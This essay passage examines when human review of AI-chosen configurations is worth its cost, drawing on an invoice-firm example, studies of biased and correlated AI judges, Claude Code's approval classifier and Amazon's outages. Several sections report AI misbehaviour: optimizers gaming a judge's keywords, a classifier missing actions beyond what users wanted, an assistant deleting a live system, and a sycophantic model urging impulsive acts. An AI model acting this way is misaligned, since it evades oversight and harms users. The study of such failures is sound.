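Repeated testing also lets faulty versions pass by luck. A version that pays one invoice in 1,000 wrongly has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 invoices without an error. If the search tries 100 versions of this quality, about five will pass, and at least one almost certainly will. The sampling formula is for a single version, so it badly understates the risk when a program keeps trying until something passes. The firm can fix this by testing only the final winner on another 3,000 invoices that the search has never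 used, and by not letting the search simply try again after a failure.

Advance approval can still limit the rate of change if it expires. If a plan lapsed after 20 releases or six months, somebody would have to review the pipeline's results so far and decide whether to continue. The plan catches only the errors that its test measures, so it would stop a version that pays the wrong amount on ordinary invoices but miss one that is rude to suppliers.

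### One line instead of 17 million

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how well advance approval can work. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs. At the 200 lines an hour recommended for careful code review, one person would need 85,000 hours to read it, or more than 40 years of full-time work. The organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day without anyone having to read it all, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

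In Lean, a large, flexible part of the software does the difficult work of translating what a person or an AI system has written into a minimal logical language. A small program called the kernel then checks each step against fixed rules. As long as the kernel is sound, an error in the large part can't get a false theorem accepted. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that the kernel has had bugs. But programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. Mint reports that two of the checkers used on this proof also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect one.

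Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask of any such proof. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists them: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. Computers can do nearly all the work of answering the last three. The first needs a person who understands the mathematics, but in this case the statement fits on one line.

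Alpöge had not written that line either. It was already in Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added a formal statement of the hypothesis. Mathematicians had therefore settled what would count as success before the proof existed, and Claude could not make its task easier by changing the question. In a selection loop, this is equivalent to people fixing a score that measures exactly what they want.

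People can skip the 17 million lines because all that matters is whether they prove the statement. But a configuration has effects beyond its stated goal, and some may be unacceptable even if it reaches that goal perfectly.

Ordinary software already shows the difference. An AI system rewrote zlib, a widely used data compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. An engineer then had Claude attack the program overnight, and Claude found two bugs. One let an attacker disable the program, and no requirement had ruled this out. The other was in the software that runs Lean programs, and the proof depended on that software being correct.

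The invoice firm's main goal would be much harder to state formally than zlib's. The firm wants the pipeline to pay correct invoices and return incorrect ones without giving customers needless work. Whether an invoice is correct can depend on a smudged figure, a phone call with the supplier or a discount agreed last year, and what counts as needless work can't be defined in Lean.

Some narrower rules can be exact. The firm could require that no payment exceed the amount on the purchase order, and that money go only to accounts on an approved list. A few lines of ordinary code between the pipeline and the bank can enforce both rules, whatever models and prompts the search has chosen. The reviewer then needs to read only those lines. The code would block the overpayments that follow when "and" becomes "or", but it would not stop candidate 5, because a pipeline that returned every invoice unpaid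 would break neither rule.

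## Letting an AI system choose or prepare the choice

A few lines of code can block an overpayment but can't determine whether the pipeline was right to return a smudged invoice. An AI model can attempt that judgment for every candidate within minutes. When a firm delegates part of the reviewer's work to such a model, what the reviewer still contributes depends on which part it delegates.

### From a summary to the final decision

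Suppose the invoice firm adds an AI judge, a language model that reads the week's eight candidates, their test results and the invoices they processed. The firm could give it any of five jobs.

| The judge's job | Most the reviewer can add per week | Does the loop wait for the reviewer? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize all eight candidates | 3 bits | Yes |
| Cut the eight to two | 1 bit | Yes |
| Recommend one of the eight | 3 bits, or 0.43 if the reviewer accepts 95% of recommendations | Yes |
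| Decide unless the reviewer objects | 1 bit, or 0.08 if the reviewer objects 1% of the time | Only until the deadline for objections |
| Decide alone | 0 bits | No |

A reviewer who reads summaries still makes the whole choice but may know only what the summaries mention. A summary could truthfully describe candidate 5 as "faster at closing unclear invoices", and the reviewer would probably count that in its favor. A summary that gives the share of invoices returned would expose the problem.

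If the judge cuts the list to two, the reviewer never sees the other six. Candidate 3 may be among them, and the reviewer wouldn't know it had been left out.

When an AI system recommends one of the eight options, the reviewer can still choose any of them. But rejecting the recommendation takes more work than accepting it, so a reviewer who is short of time will usually accept it.

When the judge's pick goes into use by default unless someone objects by Wednesday, the loop can run without the reviewer. If the reviewer takes two weeks off, two new configurations go into use without anyone having looked at them. If the judge decides alone, the reviewer has no part in the weekly cycle. People contribute only by writing the judge's instructions beforehand, then reading complaints and changing those instructions afterwards.

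Drexler divides human involvement in AI research into participation, guidance and monitoring. Participants work inside the development loop and can delay it. People can guide research by setting objectives and assessing results, or monitor it for reasons to intervene, from outside the loop. He argues that basic AI research could therefore run at full speed without human participation and still be safe, since its results need not affect the world directly. He does not extend this argument to applications, many of which he expects to need extensive human involvement. The invoice pipeline is an application, since each new configuration starts paying real suppliers on Monday.

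### Models that predict approval

An AI judge can check far more than a person can. A person who spends two hours reviewing 50 invoices will probably not encounter a fault that affects one in 100. The judge can read all 1,000 invoices and will encounter about ten with the fault, although it still has to recognize the fault.

Drexler proposed in 2019 that such a judge could learn what people approve of from existing writing and film. News, novels, court records and advice columns are full of people reacting to what others do. A model trained on them could predict whether people would approve of a proposed action, and volunteers could improve it by inventing cases that fool it. It would probably predict, without being told, that customers dislike getting back invoices that anyone could read.

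Drexler points out that predicting whether people would approve of an outcome is different from predicting the outcome. If nobody foresees that two changes will interact badly, a model may correctly predict that people would approve of both. He also thinks the criteria for approval may be fairly simple for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks that broadly affect human affairs.

Because the model is imperfect, he proposes letting it refer some cases to a person. He expects it to predict what people care about more reliably than what they would decide. It can therefore refer a case when the matter seems important to people and their verdict is uncertain, provided the answer would be useful enough to justify asking.

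Suppose a review at the invoice firm costs $100 of the reviewer's time and a bad change costs $5,000. If the model estimates a probability *p* that the reviewer would rightly reject a change, making it without review costs $5,000 × *p* on average, so a review is cheaper when *p* is above 2%. For a bank connection that could lose $500,000, the threshold falls to 0.02%. If six of the week's 64 changes exceed their thresholds, one reviewer can review all six in 12 hours, at two hours each. The weak point is the estimate of *p*, because nobody will review a terrible change that the model confidently rates as safe.

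A model that gives recommendations also needs a training objective that doesn't reward persuasion. Suppose the reviewer accepts its advice with probability *a*, and accepted advice saves *v* dollars. The average saving is *a* × *v*. If the model is trained to maximize this average, doubling *a* helps as much as doubling *v*, and the model can raise *a* by exaggerating the benefits. Drexler suggests optimizing advice for *v* alone, which removes the incentive to persuade. He warns that competition may still favor systems that give appealing advice over those that give good advice.

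### Automated approval in Claude Code

In August 2026, Anthropic made an AI classifier the default approver of its coding agent's actions for customers on several plans. In new sessions, the classifier decides whether to allow each command, so the agent no longer stops each time to ask the user. In October, the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

Anthropic's main reason was that people had largely stopped reviewing. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. An automated check provides more review than those sessions had. Anthropic's classifier had also caught far more planted dangerous commands than paid testers did.

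The company also wanted agents to work for longer without stopping. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Business customers who adopted the automated check ship about 25% more pull requests, but Anthropic does not explain how it calculated this. Teams that adopt such a feature early may have been faster anyway.

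Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, written before the change of default, explains how the check works. The agent can read files and edit the project without approval, since users can review and reverse those edits. The classifier judges most other actions, including commands and web requests. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into a bad decision. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user to decide.

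In tests on real data, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

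Anthropic wrote that the classifier was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it kept this advice when it changed the default. Some customers follow it. In Vorwerck's case studies, which Anthropic published to promote the feature, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks every step by hand when working on live infrastructure. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro reads Claude's comments on colleagues' code before the comments go out. He had earlier built his own approval system, in which a small model approved about 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person, much as Drexler proposed.

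### When the judge makes the same mistakes

The classifier and the agent it checks are both Claude models. In a selection loop, one company's model could easily likewise both propose the candidates and judge them.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI judges favor their own work. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. A model's own answer might be the best, so the researchers compared the rank each answer got from its own model with the average rank it got from the other seven.

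All eight AI judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. They did so with or without a list of criteria, and revealing the models' names reduced the preference by only 0.09 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the preference was 0.53 to 0.62 places. The comparison does not show which judge was right about any particular answer, but a bias of one place in eight can easily change which candidate wins.

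Using another company's model as the judge avoids direct self-preference, though *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges also favored models that work like them. Different models can also make the same mistakes. Suppose the model proposing configurations and the judge both read one supplier's handwritten 1 as a 7. The judge will approve a pipeline that overpays this supplier, while a clerk who knows the usual price would notice the error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found in tests that judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answer. This inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own provider. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves.

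More accurate judges do not necessarily make more independent mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. On a standard test of choosing the better of two answers, each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. If two judges each get eight items in 100 wrong and their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on fewer than one item. At 7.7 times that rate, they are both wrong on about five, so the second judge fails to catch about five of the first judge's eight errors.

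A standard formula converts this overlap into an effective number of judges. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three judges with a correlation (ρ) of 0.56 amount to 1.4 independent judges. Each added judge helps less, because the total cannot exceed 1/ρ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, mostly from 2025. They amounted to 2.2 independent judges, and an unlimited number of similar models would amount to 2.6.

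In Kohli's study, nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9% of those answers were wrong. A firm that called in a person only when its AI judges disagreed would miss these errors. The panel as a whole was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single model.

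Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent but doesn't always improve the verdict. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three strong models alone. Adding a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built for making decisions were wrong on largely the same cases.

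### Drift and flattery

An AI judge that agrees with human reviewers may stop agreeing with them when the candidates change. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test in which AI agents carry out real freelance projects and people decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. The researchers also built an AI judge, set its pass mark so that it agreed with people about four earlier models, which had passed 3.3% of the time, and then used it on two newer models.

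| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could track relative progress. But it would have badly misled a firm that needed to know whether a candidate was good enough to use. For example, in one project GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed. Noticing this meant opening the 3D file in the right software, which AI judges often can't do reliably.

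Candidates in a selection loop come under pressure to satisfy their particular judge, whereas the freelance agents were not trying to satisfy theirs. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an optimizer improving an AI agent converged on keywords that its AI judge rewarded. Nothing in the record of earlier edits suggested these keywords, but copying them raised the score with less effort than doing better work. Tuning the judge went wrong in a similar way, because it fitted the judge to ten sample cases instead of to human judgment in general.

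Clearer instructions reduce the problem but do not remove it. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) reports that a judge told to reward "helpful and factual" answers can reward polished ones that invent facts. The paper's improved criteria cut the share of deliberately exploitative answers that got high scores from 46.4% to 36.0%.

The reviewer at the invoice firm was useful because they knew things the score did not measure. An AI judge can also add such information at first. But if its verdict decides which candidates survive, the search will adapt to the verdict just as it adapts to invoices per dollar, and the verdict will become a second score rather than a substitute for the reviewer.

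### Who checks the judge

Naito objects that a second AI used to check the judge would itself need checking, and that a person who relies on an unverified checker to approve work is certifying something nobody has reviewed.

A person can end this regress without checking every candidate. The firm can have people judge a sample of invoices, compare their verdicts with the AI judge's, and use the comparison to correct for its errors. But Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the system it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of human verdicts needed by more than half. An accurate estimate that takes 300 human-checked invoices would still take at least 150 with the judge's help.

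A more capable judge could save more, but the freelance test suggests that the firm would have to repeat the comparison whenever the models behind its candidates changed. That could happen often in a search that tries new models every week.

### How AI ratings replaced human ratings in training

AI training already uses this kind of delegation. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was better. A second model learned to predict the answers and supplied the training signal, so people had to judge only a small fraction of what the robots did. Drexler cites this work in his discussion of approval models. In 2022, OpenAI used the method to train language models to follow instructions, with paid workers ranking the models' answers.

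Later that year, Anthropic had a model compare the harmlessness of answers using a written list of principles. People still wrote the principles and rated helpfulness. By 2025, developers were also training models on mathematics and programming tasks with automatic checks, such as whether the final number is right or the program passes its tests.

AI judges now commonly score open-ended answers against a list of criteria. In the usual calculation, which *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes, the model being trained gets a reward equal to a criterion's weight if the judge decides the answer meets that criterion, and zero otherwise. AI models can write the criteria too. *RubricArmor* (2026) trained three models with rewards based on AI-written criteria for 2,000 user requests, and every method it tested raised the models' scores on two benchmarks.

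A training run can therefore finish without a person rating any answers, and in that sense the replacement is complete. Developers still make some use of human preferences, however. Roy and colleagues, for example, derive their criteria from pairs of answers that people have compared.

Some recent work needs fewer but more expert human contributions. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) learned criteria for good research papers from examples of expert human writing. By these criteria, the best human papers scored 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6's, middling ones 0.95 higher and poor ones 0.37 higher. Poor human writing would therefore have added very little to the criteria, since it barely differed from what the model produced.

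Delegation made it practical to train on far more answers, and the models improved. But a list of criteria covers only what its writer thought of, and a worker comparing two answers can prefer one for a reason that isn't on the list. One training method in *RubricArmor* won more comparisons than its rivals, but the lead disappeared when the researchers controlled for length and style, which suggests that the model had partly learned to write longer, better-formatted answers. The blogger thezvi similarly complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly and poor at working out what the user wanted. That is one user's opinion, and he does not trace the problem to a particular training method.

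### AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026

Reviewers can also delegate to AI on their own initiative. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, asks researchers to review each other's papers. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran the reviews through detection software, which classed 15,899 as fully AI-generated and found some use of AI in more than half of all the reviews. Emi's company sells the software, but in a check on reviews from 2022, it classed no human-written review as fully AI-generated.

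That is an average of almost one fully AI-generated review per paper. AI-generated reviews also gave higher scores, averaging 4.4 against 4.1 for human-written ones, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Emi argues that reviewers must have delegated the judgment as well as the writing, because the scores would have been equal if they had used AI only to word their own opinions. The gap could also arise if reviewers who rely on AI are more lenient themselves. If one of a paper's four reviews is 0.3 points too generous, the paper's average score rises by less than 0.1, so the effect on most decisions was probably small.

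The loss of independence between reviewers may matter more. A paper gets several reviews so that one reviewer can notice what another missed. If two of a paper's four reviewers paste it into similar models, it may in effect have only three reviewers.

Papers with more AI-generated text got lower scores, but they may have been worse papers, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that AI judges favor AI writing. Ansari and colleagues avoided the problem of differing quality by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer.

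ICLR required reviewers to disclose their use of AI and, as it stressed in November 2025, held them responsible for the output. The organizers ran two detectors on every review and told the senior researchers overseeing each paper which reviews both detectors had flagged as fully AI-generated. They did not penalize reviewers for using AI to improve their wording if the judgments were sound. The conference had asked for human judgment and recorded a human name on each review, but many reviewers had privately delegated more of the work to AI.

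### Catching errors and choosing aims

Suppose the invoice firm's AI judge catches 90% of faulty candidates and the firm's human reviewer catches 50%. If 20 faulty candidates come up in a year, the judge misses two and the reviewer misses ten. On this measure, the firm should let the judge decide.

In most weeks, though, several of the eight candidates are sound but differ in other ways. One saves the firm more money, another pays small suppliers sooner, and a third writes longer explanations when it returns an invoice. The best choice depends on what the firm and its customers want. If the judge slightly favors long explanations, it may pick the third kind every week, and after a year suppliers will be getting two-page letters about minor errors such as a missing purchase-order number. The judge would still have its 90% record, because it never approved a candidate that anyone would call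 faulty.

The firm could instead let the judge remove faulty candidates and have the reviewer choose among those that remain. If four remain and they really differ, the reviewer can still supply two bits a week. The choice also takes less time because the judge has done most of the checking. But the loop would still have to wait for a person, and the firm may have turned to an AI judge to avoid that wait.

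## When waiting costs more than mistakes

A firm can avoid the wait by skipping review, putting each change into use as soon as the search proposes it and fixing any problems afterwards. Pressure from rivals is one reason to do this, but a firm with no rivals can have good reasons too. For example, the invoice firm keeps paying for a more expensive configuration while a cheaper one waits for review.

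Waiting can also make the work unusable. In *The Final Bottleneck*, Ronacher (2026) describes open-source projects where proposed changes wait so long that nobody can merge them, because the rest of the code has changed. The AI agent project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 open pull requests when he wrote.

Managers also notice delay more easily than the harm that good review prevents, because the firm can calculate what each day of waiting costs, while prevented losses never appear in its accounts.

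### A break-even rule

A review is worth its cost if

p × d × H > W + R

Here *p* is the chance that a change is harmful, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful change, and *H* is the loss avoided by catching it. *W* is the cost of waiting and *R* is the cost of the reviewer's time.

Suppose 1% of the invoice firm's changes are harmful, and each harmful one costs $500,000. Each working day of delay in adopting a better configuration costs the firm $2,100 in lost savings, and two hours of the reviewer's time cost $100. A review that delays a change by one day therefore costs $2,200.

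| Share of harmful changes the reviewer catches | Average loss avoided per review | Cost per review | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2,500 | $2,200 | Review |
| 44% | $2,200 | $2,200 | Either |
| 13.6% | $680 | $2,200 | Skip |

The lowest rate comes from Anthropic's paid testers reviewing dangerous commands. A reviewer that inattentive would cost the firm more than three times as much as they saved it.

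Waiting accounts for almost all of the cost of a review. Halving the wait would save $1,050 per review, compared with $50 from halving the reviewer's pay. If the wait is a day and reviewers catch 50% of errors, review is worth its cost only for changes with more than a 0.88% chance of causing the $500,000 loss. The earlier threshold of 0.02% left out both waiting and missed errors.

*H* includes only losses that a quick correction would not have prevented. If the firm would notice a bad change within an hour and could repair the damage for $5,000, a review that catches half of bad changes would be worth $25. Skipping review makes sense for such changes, and a firm may have many of them.

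### How overload makes skipping look sensible

Overloading the reviewer makes review look worse on both sides of the rule, because it lowers the catch rate and lengthens the queue.

With 15 two-hour reviews a week, the average wait before a review starts is six hours, so the process takes one working day. With 18 reviews a week, the wait is 18 hours and the process takes two and a half working days. Each review then costs $5,350. If 1% of changes are harmful, skipping review loses an average of $5,000 per change, so review isn't worth the delay even if the reviewer catches every harmful change.

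A manager who measures review at this point will find that it is slow and misses a lot, and following the rule will mean skipping it. The measurements are correct, but the firm has overloaded the reviewer. A second reviewer at the same hourly rate would cost $2,000 a week. If that raised the catch rate from 13.6% to 50%, the firm would avoid another $33,000 of losses a week across 18 changes, and the queue would be shorter too. The rule doesn't cover this option because it only compares current review with no review. However, more staff would not cure inattention that comes from habit.

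The firm could also send the reviewer fewer changes. Ronacher points out that when one stage of a process becomes much faster, people can slow the input until the later stages catch up. The open-source project Pi does this by automatically closing pull requests from anyone its maintainers do not already trust. If the invoice firm skipped review for the three least risky of its 18 changes, the other 15 would again take one day each.

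### The price of a one-day review

The faster the rest of the loop runs, the more rounds a firm loses to human review, even if the reviewer stays just as quick and careful. Suppose a review takes 24 hours and the automated search before it takes two days. Removing the review cuts a round from three days to two, so the firm gets 1.5 times as many rounds. If the search takes only two hours, removing the review cuts a round from 26 hours to two, and the firm gets 13 times as many.

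In general, the multiple is 1 + *r*/*a*, where *r* is the time for review and *a* is the time for the automated step.

| Automated step | Rounds in 30 days with review | Rounds in 30 days without review | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 8 hours | 22.5 | 90 | 4 |
| 2 hours | 27.7 | 360 | 13 |
| 5 minutes | 29.9 | 8,640 | 289 |

With a one-day review, the firm can complete at most 30 rounds in 30 days. If it pays for computers that cut each search from two days to two hours, it gains about 18 rounds a month with review and 345 without it. After buying those computers, a manager will find the reviewer much harder to justify.

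The calculation assumes that each search waits for the previous decision. The search could instead continue from the top candidate while the reviewer decides, and discard the extra work if the reviewer rejects that candidate. Every configuration would still need approval before going into service. Running ahead would remove the wait, but would not reduce the time needed to review every round. The search would finish 12 rounds a day, and reviewing them at two hours each would take 24 hours, unless the reviewer batched them by looking only at the last.

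The other assumption is that gains do not shrink, so the 300th round is worth as much as the first. If each round instead improves the pipeline by 80% as much as the one before, the first 28 rounds provide 99.8% of the available improvement. Skipping review would still get the firm through those 28 rounds in about two days instead of a month, but the other 332 would add almost nothing. If each round also made the next search better, gains could grow, and the firm would lose more improvement to review than the table shows.

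### A product that agents built at OpenAI

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that made human review optional. Starting in late August 2025, the team had Codex, the company's coding agent, write an entire software product, including the tests and documentation. After five months, the product had about a million lines of code, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The number of engineers directing the agents grew from three to seven over that time. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

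People on the team may review pull requests but do not have to. Codex checks its own change, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until they all approve. It often merges the change itself. Few checks can block a merge, and the team often deals with intermittent test failures in a later run. Lopopolo reasons that agents produce far more than people have time to look at, so "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." He adds that the same practice would be irresponsible in a team with low output.

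The engineers could not have read all the code carefully anyway. At 200 lines an hour, a million lines would take 5,000 hours, but three full-time engineers work about 2,600 hours in five months.

Corrections were easy but still took time. Codex copied existing patterns in the code, including bad ones, and the team used to spend every Friday cleaning up. For three engineers, that is 24 hours a week, or about 20 minutes per pull request at the average rate of 70 a week. The team then turned its preferences into rules that software can check. Agents now regularly look for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Other programs enforce strict limits on which parts of the code may depend on which. The engineers still made important choices, but in advance, by setting rules, priorities and acceptance criteria.

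The stakes were fairly low. The product's users were several hundred OpenAI employees and some outside testers, so a bad change would mostly inconvenience colleagues who could report it. The break-even rule supports skipping review here, but not for a pipeline that pays suppliers. Lopopolo warns that the approach depends heavily on how this project is organized, and that others should not expect it to work without a similar investment. He also says the team does not know whether code written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years. His employer sells Codex, and he gives no figures for how often unreviewed changes broke something.

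A reply on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, also called *Harness Engineering*, argues that such a setup does not have to aim to eliminate human input, but should direct it to where it matters most. The rule leads to the same conclusion if a firm applies it separately to each kind of change.

### Much more code, slightly more software

OpenAI's team removed a human stage that was holding up its agents. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimated how much such stages hold up software development in general. This MIT and Wharton study, which attributed the gap between code and releases to human bottlenecks, covers more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier.

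Three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, together raised commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases rose by only 30%. Part of the gap between commits and releases comes from the method, because the study counts no effect on releases from agents that work alone, which cannot publish a release themselves. Without those agents, commits still rose by about 140%, so most of the gap remains.

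Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, they work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so extra code is useless without extra human effort. The model fit the data best at 0.25, which is close to zero. If human effort became 10% more expensive relative to code, developers would shift the mix between them by only about 2.5%.

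With these estimates, doubling the output of one stage raises the next stage's output by about 43% if human effort stays the same. Even unlimited output from one stage would raise the next by only about 59%. The formula for this limit is

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)) = 0.25^(−1/3) ≈ 1.59

where σ is the elasticity, 0.25, and θ is 0.75, meaning that 1% more input from the previous stage initially raises output by 0.75%.

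Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylized, and they fitted it only to autocomplete data. Newer agents increased the number of files, commits and pull requests by more than the model predicts, probably because they also help with later stages. Human effort may therefore limit output less as the tools improve.

The model assumes that AI output has no value until a person reviews it, unless the stage has become fully automatic. It therefore can't show how much a firm would gain by skipping review while AI output still needs it, so these results alone are not enough reason for a manager to remove people from the later stages.

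The study's app-store data suggest that some developers overestimate how much they lose by waiting. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the 2025 surge to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months did not increase. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps were poor or users had no attention to spare for them. Either way, if nobody uses the extra software, releasing it a day later does little harm. The invoice firm's case is different because it would actually save $2,100 a day.

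### Losses that the rule can miss

The break-even rule is only as accurate as the firm's estimate of *H*, and a firm has little reason to include losses that fall on others. Suppose a harmful change costs $500,000 in total, but the firm bears only $100,000 and its customers and suppliers bear the rest. A review costs $2,200. With a 50% catch rate, it saves the firm $500 on average, so the firm skips it, even though it would prevent an average of $2,500 in total losses.

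Delay can also hurt outsiders. If a new configuration would stop the pipeline from rejecting readable invoices, customers do unnecessary work every day it waits for a reviewer. Counting everyone's losses therefore does not always favor review.

A 2025 update made ChatGPT sycophantic, and the model fueled users' anger and urged them to act impulsively before OpenAI could withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because it gave more weight to the automated tests, which looked good, and to a small trial in which users liked the new version.

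OpenAI corrected the problem quickly by software standards. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, recognized the problem by Sunday, and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. Restoring the old version could not undo the conversations people had already had, or anything they had done as a result. OpenAI later promised to explicitly approve the model's behavior before each launch, and to block a launch based on testers' judgment even if trial results looked good.

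The rule is also less reliable when harm is irreversible, because it uses averages, and a firm benefits from a good average only if it survives long enough. If a $500,000 loss would bankrupt the invoice firm, 100 unreviewed changes, each with a 1% risk of causing that loss, would give it a 63% chance of bankruptcy. Review that caught half of these losses would reduce the chance only to 39%. The firm would do better to limit the size of the loss, for example by capping payments at an amount the search cannot change.

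Harm that appears late is easy to underestimate. Suppose a bad change loses $10,000 a day. If the firm notices after two days, it loses $20,000, and a review that catches half of such changes is worth $100. If the firm takes 50 days to notice, it loses $500,000, and the review is worth $2,500. By then, a loop with two-hour rounds would have built 600 more rounds on the bad change, and the firm would have to give up every improvement since or work out which ones it can keep.

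Harm that appears late also distorts the firm's estimate of *p*. A firm that has skipped review for a month without visible damage may conclude that its changes are safe, when the damage just hasn't appeared yet.

### Amazon adds human reviewers

Failures can persuade a firm to bring back human review. In December 2025, an outage in one region disabled AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. According to the newsletter Last Week in AWS, Amazon's AI coding assistant, Kiro, had deleted and rebuilt part of a live system. Amazon blamed badly configured access permissions and said the same thing could have happened with any tool, or with none. Its remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

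More serious failures followed on Amazon's shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four severe incidents in one week of March 2026, including one in which shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, reported that Amazon then began a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems. Engineers had to document each change to these systems and get two reviews before putting it into use.

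Amazon disputes how much AI contributed to the failures. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts a report that senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior colleagues. Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved such a tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal page. Amazon's denial and NDTV's report can both be true if the two-review rule covered every change to the critical systems, whether or not the engineer had used AI.

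The reset fits the break-even rule well because Amazon applied it to systems where a fault is expensive, not to all its code. The company also still values speed. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that revised guidelines for engineers emphasize results for customers over how much AI they use. But it also reports that one AWS team took an AI model from concept to public release in less than a week.

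Amazon had an unusually clear reason to slow down, because a shop that can't take payments loses sales immediately and everyone can see why. The invoice firm would get no such warning about wrongly returned invoices.

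## Does competition force developers to remove human choice?

Amazon slowed down after failures that its customers could see. A firm whose failures stay hidden may worry more about a rival that puts its top-scoring configurations straight into use. Several writers on AI risk argue that this kind of rivalry will push people out of decisions in general. Applied to the invoice firm's reviewer, their reasoning has five steps:

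1. Human choice slows selection.
2. The delay matters to a developer's position against its rivals.
3. Automated choice does at least as well on whatever customers or rivals measure.
4. Developers who fall behind copy the leaders or lose their influence.
5. Nothing imposes the same delay on every developer.

If all five steps are true, human choice will disappear or become nominal. The argument fails if any step is false. For example, a firm whose customers don't care about the delay from human review can keep its reviewers no matter how good automated choice becomes.

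### A fixed lag or a growing gap

A reviewer slows the loop if the next search has to wait for the decision, and the faster the search runs, the more rounds the firm loses. But some human choices save time. In Woolley and Stanley's maze experiments, a few choices by a person sped up the search, presumably by steering it toward useful behaviours early. If the score already guides the search well, though, waiting for a person mostly slows it down.

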